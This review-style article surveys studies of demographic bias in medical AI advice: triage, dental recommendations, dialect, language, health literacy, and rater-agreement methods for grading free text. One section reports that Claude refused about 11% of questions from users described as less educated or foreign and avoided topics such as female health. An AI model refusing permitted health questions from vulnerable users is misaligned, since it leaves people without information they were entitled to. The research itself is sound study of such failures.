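In the dental study, all three models recommended slightly more invasive treatment for at least one non-White group. The largest difference was 0.052 points on a five-point scale, for Hispanic patients in GPT-5.4. More invasive treatment is not necessarily more or better care. The scale places extraction above a root canal, even though a root canal saves the tooth. Saravi and colleagues did not check which recommendations were right. The models' answers differed from each other far more than any one model's answers changed with the patient's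 race. When no race or sex was stated, Gemini gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 85.1% of the X-rays, and Claude did so for 2.6%.

### Emergency triage

Triage levels are easier to interpret because they have a clear order. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) took a public set of 205 emergency patients and varied each usable record across 12 combinations of race and sex. On the Emergency Severity Index, where a lower number is more urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave White men an average level of 3.05, Black men 2.58 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38. These gaps are large and in the opposite direction from what the 2019 case would predict.

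Lee and colleagues write that White men had the lowest priority in every model, but their figures show this in only three of the seven, including one tie. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step before answering, the gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women shrank from about two-thirds of a level to less than a quarter. OpenAI's o3-mini, which is built to reason before it answers, showed no significant effect of race or sex.

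The researchers suggest that safety training may have caused the reversal. Developers reward models for avoiding prejudice against minorities, which could teach the models to favour those groups even on questions where identity should not matter. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after such training.

The direction of the error for women varies between models. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini and two Claude 3 models gave women more urgent levels than men. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash more often gave women the less urgent level. The history of women's treatment is therefore not enough to predict the direction of a model's error, since the developers of all these models had access to the same history.

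In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models triaged 352 emergency visits by children. They added one phrase at a time about the child's background and compared the model's new answer with its answer to the original case. They told the models in the prompt to ignore such information. The table shows how often the added phrase changed the urgency assigned by Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models.

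| Phrase added | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |

Signs of poverty or a language barrier mostly raised the urgency the model assigned, while signs of financial comfort lowered it. Race had almost no effect on the balance between increases and decreases. The researchers chose visits with detailed clinical information, so the model had less reason to treat poverty as a clue to illness missing from the notes. This makes the result stronger evidence against the prediction than one from sparse notes would be. But they report the direction for each group in only two versions of one model, so it may not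 hold for the others.

The second version had further training on about 117,000 case descriptions labelled with the triage levels that nurses had assigned. Aljohani and colleagues cite earlier research finding disparities in nurses' triage by race, language and insurance. If the model had learned these disparities, its answers should have shifted in the predicted direction. Instead, they became more stable. Overall, background phrases changed 5.3% of them, compared with 16.0% before the further training. The phrase "low-income area" lowered the urgency in 1.7% of cases, while "high-income neighbourhood" lowered it in 4.0%.

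This does not show that the nurses' labels were fair. The hospital record fields that the researchers list do not include race or income. If the training cases also rarely mentioned race or income, the model could not have learned to connect those words with a nurse's decision. It could still have learned to underrate symptoms or circumstances that are more common among poor children, much as the 2019 algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs without using race as an input.

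Arrival by ambulance may be one such route. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance. In hospital records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. A model that relies on mode of arrival could therefore give White patients higher priority, as the 2019 case would predict, even if it ignored race.

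Zhang infers this from two separate findings and does not show that Black patients received less urgent levels as a result. The first finding has some independent support, because mentioning that an ambulance had alerted the hospital in advance raised the urgency level that Qwen2.5-7B assigned in 27.6% of paediatric cases. But an ambulance crew's warning can contain real medical information, so a model should not necessarily ignore it. A test that changes only the patient's race would miss any bias of this kind.

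### Recalled medical beliefs

A model can also learn a false belief about a group from medical texts and repeat it. The best-known test of this is Omiye et al. (2023). *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four commercial models in that test repeated discredited claims about race, including supposed differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds.

Both beliefs would lead to errors in the predicted direction. A doctor who thinks Black people naturally have smaller lungs can mistake a poor breathing test result for a normal one and leave the disease untreated. A doctor who thinks Black people feel less pain may give them less pain relief. Unlike the spending records in the 2019 case, these claims are false. A developer can correct a false claim by training the model on the right answer, which is easier than finding a new label.

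Another early study, by Zack et al., found that GPT-4 made errors in both directions. As predicted, it recommended advanced imaging less often for under-represented racial groups than for White patients, according to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review. But when the researchers asked it to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common in Black Americans, it described a Black patient 97% of the time, as Lee and colleagues recount. This exaggerated link could make doctors too quick to suspect the disease in Black patients and too slow to suspect it in others.

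The review also cites studies that found no racial difference, including one on GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that Zack et al. found no persistent bias against any one group in GPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses. So even for GPT-4 alone, the direction of the error depended on the question.

Evidence from newer models bears on these beliefs only indirectly. Young and Matthews' null result on pain suggests that the belief that Black patients feel less pain does not strongly influence recent models. But that study had models rate pain in particular cases, while Omiye et al. asked models about medical claims. A model could do well on one task and badly on the other.

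Wang and colleagues asked seven newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The children differed in only one characteristic, such as race or family income. The models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions, and most attributed higher risk to Black and Hispanic children than to White children on most topics.

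These answers assign disadvantaged children more risk rather than less, but they are a poor test of the prediction. The prompts gave almost no clinical detail, and obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the models may have been repeating average rates. But in the question, all other conditions were equal. If those conditions include diet, exercise and access to healthcare, much of the reason for the difference in average rates disappears, and "neither" might have been the better answer.

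### Do forecasts inherit the problem more than advice does?

GPT-3.5's cost projections followed the 2019 pattern, while many later recommendations went the other way. One hypothesis is that a forecast has to reflect the health system's inequalities to be accurate. If hospitals spend less on Black patients, a model has to predict lower spending. Advice about what a patient should receive doesn't have to reflect those inequalities, since medical guidelines usually recommend the same treatment for the same condition and developers reward answers that treat people equally. If so, forecasts would inherit the proxy problem, while training would remove it from advice or even reverse it.

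The support for this is weak. The clearest result on cost comes from one model released in 2023, and the pattern was already weaker in GPT-4. Most of the contrary results on advice come from later models and different cases, so the difference may be due to the models' age rather than the type of question. If so, current models might also give similar cost forecasts for Black and White patients.

Yang, Liu and colleagues asked the same model for both treatment advice and cost forecasts, and their results also provide some evidence against the hypothesis. In 11 of the 200 cases, reviewers judged that GPT-3.5 had given White patients clearly better treatment. For example, it recommended surgery for some White cancer patients but conservative care for Black patients. The model's advice and its cost forecasts therefore favoured the same group in these cases. However, the reviewers belonged to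 the research team and compared the versions by race, so their expectations could have influenced their judgements.

Alternatively, money may matter more than whether the model is forecasting or advising. Income affected scan recommendations in the Mount Sinai study, and insurance affected referrals in China. In both cases, the model may have been asked what a patient should get and answered with what such patients usually get. But income and insurance did not affect scan recommendations in the Chinese study, and poverty made children's triage more urgent in the study by Aljohani and colleagues. Neither version of the hypothesis explains all the results.

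A better test would give one current model detailed cases and ask it to forecast each patient's spending and recommend care. Researchers would change only the patient's identity, rerun each prompt to measure the noise, and compare the forecasts with real spending on similar patients. If the hypothesis is right, forecasts would fall for groups on whom hospitals spend less, while the amount of care recommended would stay the same or rise. Whatever the test showed about recommended care, a hospital that used accurate cost forecasts from a language model to allocate nurses' time would repeat the 2019 error.

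## Differences caused by how people write and use the answers

The 2019 algorithm used insurance claims, which record illnesses as standard codes, so two patients with the same claims got the same score however they spoke or spelled. A chatbot instead responds to whatever the user writes. Two people with the same chest pain may write in different dialects or languages, mention different details and make different spelling mistakes, and each difference changes the tokens from which the model calculates its answer. The user then has to read the answer and decide what to do.

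Errors at either step can occur without a biased label. Even with a model trained on a perfect measure of patient benefit, the model could misread a message or the user could misunderstand a correct reply. The closest counterpart in the 2019 case is missing data, because patients who rarely saw a doctor had fewer diagnoses in their claims.

### Typos, tone and advice to stay at home

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether medically irrelevant changes to a message affect the advice. They used 61 invented cancer cases and 147 health questions from a Reddit forum, leaving out conditions that affect only one sex. They made nine altered versions of each:

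- two that swapped or removed the patient's gender
- two that made the message sound uncertain ("kind of", "maybe") or colourful ("wow", "really")
- one that turned full stops into exclamation marks
- two that added typos or stray spaces
- two that put everything in lower case or in capitals

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. A small language model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or receive some other clinical resource. The researchers also reran the original messages to measure how much the answers varied by chance, and subtracted that variation from their results. The table shows the adjusted results for advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

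| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column relies on clinicians' own answers, which were available for most cases. Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved enough to offset the new errors. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the extra patients the models wrongly advised to stay home.

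Most of the changes also made the models switch to wrongly advising against seeing a clinician more often for women than for men. When the message contained stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The models changed their advice about managing at home more often for men, but they more often wrongly advised women to stay home.

Gourabathina and colleagues then removed the patients' gender and asked each model to guess it. There were similar gaps between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men. The models may therefore react to implied gender, although their guesses could also reflect differences in the patients' complaints.

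The evidence is stronger for tone than for gender. When Yang, Levy and colleagues compared similar edits with ordinary paraphrases, only colourful language had a clearly larger effect. Tone can also carry some medical information, as when a patient writes "I think I've developed a rash" and expresses a doubt that a doctor might reasonably consider.

It is less clear which patients these results apply to. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and stray spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience of technology, but software inserted these errors at random, which only crudely imitates how people write. In a separate test on exam-style cases, each of seven edits lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount, roughly five to nine points. The researchers interpret their results as a sign of general brittleness, and do not claim that a particular edit will reliably push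 advice in one direction.

### Dialect

Dialect can affect both the rewards used in training and what happens when someone asks a question. Some chatbots first search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the language model. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested this search step on 112,165 patient questions and doctors' replies from a health website. They added features of African American Vernacular English to 4,999 of the questions and checked how highly six search systems ranked the doctor's original reply.

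The right reply scores 1/r when it is ranked in position r, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. All six systems scored lower on the dialect versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. A gap of 0.05 would arise if the right reply dropped from first to second place on one question in ten.

This probably overstates the effect of dialect, because the software that rewrote the questions also introduced errors. One rewritten question read "how might can that renal functions be monitored". The researchers therefore also tested 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as containing features of the dialect. The gap was larger than before in five of the six systems, but these questions also covered different topics, with more about periods and babies. Translating them into mainstream English did not close the gap, so topic may explain part of it.

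Tang and colleagues did not test the chatbot's final answer. A capable model might answer well even if the search returned a poor document.

The reading level of a prompt can also affect the answer. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests with yes-or-no health questions, each extra school grade of reading difficulty raised GPT-5.2's probability of recommending that the user seek care by 0.5 percentage points and lowered Llama 3.1's by 1.2 points. Over six grades, that is a rise of about 3 points for GPT-5.2 and a fall of about 7 for Llama 3.1. Much of the variation in reading level came from earlier conversations that the researchers placed before the question, so these figures may not apply to short messages.

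### Other languages

*HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models in nine languages, using multiple-choice questions and tests of whether one statement follows from another. Proprietary models were the most accurate and varied least between languages. Qwen3-32B-thinking was the most accurate of the other models overall, but it scored 21.7 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which have more available text and include English and Chinese.

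In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), the language of the prompt also affected the accuracy of diagnoses and the quality of the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was the only model for which prompt language had no overall effect, which suggests that better reasoning may narrow the gap between languages.

Long-form answers are harder to compare across languages because somebody has to grade them in each one. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared answers to 30 HealthBench questions. Experts gave Gemini 2.5 Flash average scores of 68% in Swahili, 54% in Yoruba and 52% in French. Different experts graded each language, so some of the variation may come from how strict they were. English had the lowest score (44%), but it isn't comparable with the others because a language model graded those answers.

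Translating answers is one way to check for bias in the grading. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), which does not focus on medicine, found that an automated judge rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. English answers translated into Hindi still scored well, which suggests that the answers originally written in Hindi really were worse.

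### Health literacy and education

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions. They wrote each question in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and with wording that suggested high or low health literacy. The low-literacy versions used fewer medical terms and less structured sentences but asked for the same information. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers that left out more of what the user needed.

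All five models left out more when the wording suggested low health literacy. The average difference was 0.12 points, small compared with the 0.79-point gap between the best and worst models. Colloquial style made almost no difference to this score. Four of the five models left out less in Chinese than in English, and users were not at a disadvantage overall in Chinese.

The answers left out information, but two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. Shorter answers may suit some readers, such as the women in Mumbai who preferred short next steps to detailed guidelines, but in this test the answers to low-literacy wording also contained fewer concrete next steps. Xu and colleagues excluded urgent problems, so it is unclear whether a model would also leave out a warning to go to hospital.

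In an older test, the prompt described the user's background directly. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It avoided topics including female health and anatomy.

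Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. This would be a proxy-label problem, but they did not test this explanation.

The refusals may no longer happen. The newer models in *MIRA* almost never avoided a question, though that test suggested low literacy through wording and did not state the user's education. The 2024 biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and real users rarely introduce themselves this way. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could build up a similar profile.

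### From the answer to the decision

Even a good answer helps only if the user understands it and acts on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Doctors had agreed in advance on the right level of care for each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

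| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using their normal sources, mostly search engines and trusted health websites, chose the right level of care about as often as chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of people using their normal sources would have done so.

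GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Many participants who saw a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

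Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

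Missing information affects some models more than others. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly stable whichever type of information was missing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was less accurate without the patient's medical history. Confident statements easily swayed GPT-4o, so a user who confidently stated a wrong diagnosis could lead it to a wrong answer.

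Bean and colleagues' main results combine all participants, so they show a gap between models and people but not whether groups of people differed. The supplement gives results by sex and tests of whether education, English fluency and other characteristics affected the results. All participants spoke English and took part online, which excluded many of the people most likely to have trouble with a chatbot.

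The three models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and users may supply more of the missing details if a model's replies include more follow-up questions. But Bean and colleagues warn that better models could widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform when using it.

### What tests on tidy cases miss

Most attribute-swap tests use complete cases and evaluate only the model's answer. Suppose that two groups have equally serious illnesses and the model is equally accurate for both.

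| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give enough detail | 80% | 60% |
| Those users who then get the right advice | 90% | 90% |
| Those who then act on it | 70% | 50% |
| Users who succeed at all three steps | 50% | 27% |

The bottom row is the product of the three rows above it. A clinician-written case supplies all the details, so a test based on such cases would give 90% for both groups and would not show the difference in outcomes.

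The same answer can also help some people more than others. "See a doctor tomorrow" is useful to someone with insurance and a flexible job, but much less useful to someone who can't pay for the visit or take the day off.

Exam scores are a poor substitute for testing with users. In several of Bean and colleagues' scenarios, a model answered over 80% of related medical exam questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but people then use them for very different tasks.

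Simulated patients can perform differently from real ones. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. The simulated users also had difficulty with different scenarios than the real users did. An auditor who asked a model to imitate patients with little education would first have to check the imitation against real patients.

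### The case for wider access

These comparisons can make chatbots look worse than they are for people with few alternatives. In *Using large language models to promote health equity*, Pierson, Shanmugam, Obermeyer and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the benefits. They sampled 40 papers on language models and equity, and classed 34 as focused on harms and six as focused on opportunities.

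Pierson and colleagues argue that a chatbot can answer a specific question in the user's own language and explain a medical report in plain words, while a search engine can only point to existing pages. This could matter most to people who cannot see or afford a doctor. They present chatbots as a supplement to efforts to improve access to care, not a replacement.

The argument has some force because a chatbot that serves one user well does not usually take anything from another, whereas places in the 2019 care programme were limited. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of good decisions from 40% to 65% in a well-served group and from 20% to 35% in a poorly served one. The gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points, but both groups are better off.

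Pierson and colleagues do not test whether chatbots help in this way. Some evidence is encouraging, such as the Chinese answers in *MIRA* and the stability of proprietary models across languages in *HealMed*. But Bean and colleagues found no benefit over people's usual sources, and the Pew survey found that lower-income adults in the United States used chatbots for health less than upper-income adults.

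Neither result settles the matter, because Bean and colleagues' control group could consult the National Health Service website in their own language, and a chatbot might do much more for someone without a comparable source. The Pew figures show who uses chatbots but not how much each user benefits. The most direct test would be to repeat the randomised experiment with people who have trouble getting care, let them ask in their own words and language, and compare their decisions with those of similar people who have only their usual sources.

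## Measuring bias in free text

Researchers have to turn a long-form answer into data before they can find bias in its explanations, warnings, and implied recommendation. They do this in four main ways.

| Method | What it involves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grading by people | Experts or ordinary users score the answer against a rubric | Problems the graders do not recognise |
| Coding of content | Researchers list themes and record which ones appear in each answer | How well the answer covers a theme |
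| Text statistics | Software compares the wording or meaning of two texts | Whether a difference matters medically |
| Automated judges | A language model scores the answer | Errors the judge would make itself |

All four methods have trouble detecting omissions. Suppose a man and a woman describe the same chest pain and get the same advice, except that the woman's answer lacks the sentence on when to call an ambulance. Everything in her answer is true, so a grader who sees only that answer has to notice unprompted that something is missing. A researcher coding for "safety advice" will mark it as present if the answer mentions any other precaution. Software will rate the two answers as nearly identical because only one sentence differs. An automated judge can check the answer against a list of required points, but it will catch the omission only if someone included when to call an ambulance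 on the list.

### Six kinds of bias and three rubrics

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed methods that later studies have borrowed. Most of the researchers worked for Google, and they tested its medical model Med-PaLM 2, which newer models have since superseded. After discussions with equity specialists and physicians and a review of the model's mistakes, they defined six kinds of bias:

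- information that is wrong for some groups, such as a claim that young people do not get joint disease
- neglect of some groups' experiences, such as an answer on incontinence that covers only women who have given birth
- stereotyped language
- no mention of structural causes, such as poor access to screening when a group's cancers are found late
- failure to challenge a prejudiced assumption in the question
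- the potential to withhold opportunities, resources or information from some groups

Three of the six are omissions, since an answer can leave out a group's experience, a structural cause or a correction.

Raters used three rubrics to look for these biases. Under the independent rubric, a rater reads one answer and reports no bias, minor bias or significant bias. Under the pairwise rubric, a rater decides which of two answers to the same question is more biased. Under the counterfactual rubric, a rater reads the answers to two questions that differ only in the person's identity or circumstances and judges whether the answers together show bias.

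The questions came from EquityMedQA, a collection of seven new datasets with 4,619 examples. The questions are adversarial, meaning they were designed to draw out biased answers.

| Dataset | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Questions with typos, confusing wording and often an openly prejudiced premise |
| EHAI | 300 | Well-meant questions on topics with known health disparities in the US |
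| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions people wrote to target Med-PaLM 2's known failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Variations that Med-PaLM 2 generated from questions it had answered badly |
| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Human-written pairs that differ in identity or context |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Pairs that Med-PaLM 2 generated |

Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the US public gave 17,099 ratings. The equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to the adversarial questions and 3.0% of answers to 1,061 ordinary health questions. Physicians reported a similar rate, 14.1%, for the adversarial questions.

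The difference between 12.6% and 3.0% shows that the adversarial questions worked, but 12.6% doesn't estimate how often patients would get a biased answer. Two of the datasets started from 121 Med-PaLM 2 answers that at least one physician had already flagged. A newer model might do better on those datasets simply because it has different weaknesses.

In the pairwise comparisons, raters usually saw no difference between Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, Med-PaLM. On ordinary questions, equity experts favoured Med-PaLM 2 in 19.3% of pairs and Med-PaLM in 2.0%. Both expert groups preferred Med-PaLM 2 more often when it was compared with physicians' answers than when it was compared with Med-PaLM. Auditors therefore have reason to doubt that physicians' answers are an unbiased standard.

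### Counting the votes

The reported rate of bias depended heavily on who rated the answers. All three groups rated answers to both ordinary and adversarial questions, usually with three or more raters from each group per answer. The table covers the 238 questions whose answers all three groups rated.

| Raters | Share of all ratings that reported bias | Share of answers biased by majority vote |
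|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 1.7% |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8.0% |
| Members of the public | 43% | 21.0% |

The first column of figures pools the ratings, counting each one separately. Under a majority vote, an answer counts as biased only if most of its raters report bias. An any-vote count requires only one such report, and it gave higher rates than pooling in every group.

Opinions also varied among members of the public. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, and people aged 65 or over in 22%. Black participants reported it in 59% and White participants in 37%. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may bring a wider range of experience than the experts, but may also report bias out of caution when a question needs medical knowledge. For the same answers, a developer who hired only physicians could truthfully report a much lower rate of bias than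 one who asked young adults.

Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, used two of the three rubrics to test GPT-4o on palliative care. They wrote 100 adversarial questions, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain. They also wrote 84 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative care physicians rated every answer.

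For the adversarial questions, raters reported bias in 33% of ratings, most often because GPT-4o had not challenged a prejudiced assumption. There were no ordinary questions for comparison, so this figure describes only how the model handled adversarial questions in July 2024. For the pairs, the rate of bias depended on how the ratings were combined. It was 26% when all ratings were pooled, 15% when a majority of raters had to report bias, and 57% when one rater was enough.

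A simple calculation shows how little the three physicians agreed. If each had flagged 26% of pairs at random, the expected rates would have been

any-vote = 1 − (1 − 0.26)³ = 59%

majority vote = 3 × 0.26² − 2 × 0.26³ = 17%

The actual rates of 57% and 15% are close to these, so the physicians mostly flagged different pairs, even after a training session meant to make their grading uniform. All three flagged about 6% of pairs, compared with 2% expected at random. This figure follows from the average number of flags per pair, which was 3 × 0.26 = 0.78, after subtracting 0.57 and 0.15.

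### Rater agreement and a missed falsehood

Pfohl and colleagues measured agreement with two statistics that give very different impressions. Their figures imply that two physicians rating the same answer agreed on whether it was biased 86.9% of the time. Randolph's kappa treats 50% as the level expected by chance, because there are two options:

kappa = (0.869 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.74

That looks respectable. But physicians flagged only 7.8% of answers, and two people who each flagged 7.8% at random would disagree just 2 × 0.078 × 0.922 = 14.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha uses this as its baseline:

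alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 0.131 ÷ 0.144 = 0.09

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The equity experts' alpha was 0.12 and the public's was 0.02. On the swapped pairs, the physicians' alpha was −0.11, so they agreed slightly less than chance would predict.

Pfohl and colleagues argue that low agreement among raters does not necessarily mean the ratings are poor, because people with different backgrounds may notice different problems. If so, an any-vote count has the advantage of including problems that only some raters notice. But it is hard to tell which flags are right, because a rater's report of bias has no ground truth comparable to the blood tests that the 2019 audit could use to check a patient's score.

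The nine questions that Omiye et al. wrote about discredited racial beliefs came closest to providing a check on the ratings, because medical knowledge settles some of the answers. Med-PaLM 2 produced the false answer that Black people have thicker skin than White people, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. The older Med-PaLM had given the correct answer, that skin thickness is unrelated to colour, but two of the five equity experts judged the newer model's answer less biased and only one favoured the older model's. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended outdated kidney formulas with an adjustment for race.

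Some raters may not have known the facts, and others may have been tired or hurried. The typical expert spent a little over a minute on each item. Most datasets had only one rating per answer from each expert group, so the study probably missed many errors of this kind.

Adding raters helps only if the rule for counting their votes is suitable. Suppose a rater has a 20% chance of noticing a false claim about race and a 3% chance of wrongly flagging a sound answer.

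| Method | False claims caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20% | 3% |
| Three raters, majority vote | 10% | 0.3% |
| Three raters, any-vote | 49% | 9% |

A majority vote makes this problem worse because two people have to notice something that most people miss. For rare but dangerous errors, an auditor would do better to count every answer that at least one person flags, then have a specialist check those answers against the medical evidence.

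Raters may also report bias when an answer is merely poor. Pfohl and colleagues' raters assessed only bias and had no separate place to record that an answer was vague or incomplete. Some disagreement among raters may reflect different views about when a poor answer counts as biased.

### When two answers ought to differ

Attribute-swap tests usually assume that the right answer stays the same when the patient's identity changes. Under the counterfactual rubric, raters instead decide first whether the ideal answers differ, then whether the actual answers show bias.

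For some pairs, the ideal answers are clearly the same. For example, the formula for kidney function should not change because a patient is Black. Other pairs should get different answers. Moving a patient with a fever from one country to another can change the most likely diagnosis, and a man and a woman asking about breast cancer have different risks. One of the EHAI questions comes from someone who is coughing up blood, has a low income and no insurance, and wants lung cancer screening. An answer that ignored this patient's finances would be consistent with the answer a wealthy patient gets, but it would be much less useful.

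Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings of the human-written pairs, and equity experts in 18.3%. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content, which is the assumption behind a flip rate. When they thought the ideal answers differed, reported bias had no clear relationship to how similar the actual answers were. A flip rate would be meaningless for those pairs, because the answer may need to change.

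The experts did not always agree on whether the ideal answers to a pair of questions differed. Equity experts were more likely than physicians to say they did, perhaps because they gave more weight to a patient's circumstances. In the palliative care study, physicians judged that the ideal answers should be the same in 91% of ratings, but most of GPT-4o's answers differed in content. That makes the differences harder to justify, though the physicians reported bias in only about a quarter of ratings.

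### Coding what an answer contains

One way to measure bias in free text is to record what each answer contains and then look for differences between patient groups. This avoids asking people whether an answer is biased, which invites disagreement about what bias means. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 9,600 nursing care plans from GPT-4. Every plan concerned the same incident, in which a heart patient insults a nurse who has failed to insert a drip. The researchers varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and urban or rural home to make 96 profiles, and ran each one 100 times so that chance variation would largely average out.

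Two researchers read about 1,000 plans, agreed on eight themes and recorded which ones appeared in each of the 9,600 plans. After adjustment for the patient's other characteristics, plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the surroundings. Plans for women were 10% less likely than those for men to cover safety management. Plans for rural patients were 23% more likely to mention family support.

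These differences in the text are real, but it is hard to know which are unfair. Family support might be especially useful to someone who lives far from a hospital, or its inclusion might reflect an assumption that rural relatives will do the nurses' work. The coding also misses differences within a theme. Communication and emotional support each appeared in more than 99.9% of plans, so a plan with one comforting sentence counted the same as one with a full page on calming the patient.

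Two experienced cardiac nurses then scored 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for safety, completeness and suitability for practice. The two methods agreed for women, whose plans scored 0.34 points lower on safety than men's. They conflicted for low-income patients, whose plans were less likely to contain one of the themes but scored higher than middle-income patients' plans, by 0.33 points on completeness and 0.18 on suitability. High-income and middle-income plans had almost the same scores, so the choice of comparison group does not explain the conflict.

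One possible explanation, which Bai and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that GPT-4 wrote shorter, more directive plans for poorer patients, making them easier for nurses to use but giving patients less explanation and choice. An audit could have found bias against poorer patients if it only counted themes, or bias in their favour if it only used the nurses' scores.

The nurses agreed with each other far more than the raters in the Google study did, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.81. These kappas correct for each nurse's scoring habits, so they are stricter than Randolph's. The nurses had clear definitions, a practice session and a single familiar situation. They scored only quality, and the researchers then looked for bias in the average scores. But both nurses came from the same department of one hospital, and people with similar training can agree with each other and still miss the same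 things. The study also did not vary the patient's race.

### Comparing words and meanings

Software can compare far more text than people can read. A common method converts each text to a vector, called an embedding, and measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 meaning they point in the same direction. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used this method in *MEDEQUALQA* to compare GPT-4.1's medical reasoning when a case referred to the patient as "he", "she" or "they". The researchers removed one important symptom or condition at a time from 2,000 questions, producing about 23,000 versions for each set of pronouns.

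The average similarity between reasoning for different pronouns was about 0.85, and about 5% of pairs scored below 0.73. The researchers read a sample of pairs scoring near 0.73 and found differences in which symptom the model treated as decisive, the order of its steps, whether it included a test or treatment, and its tone.

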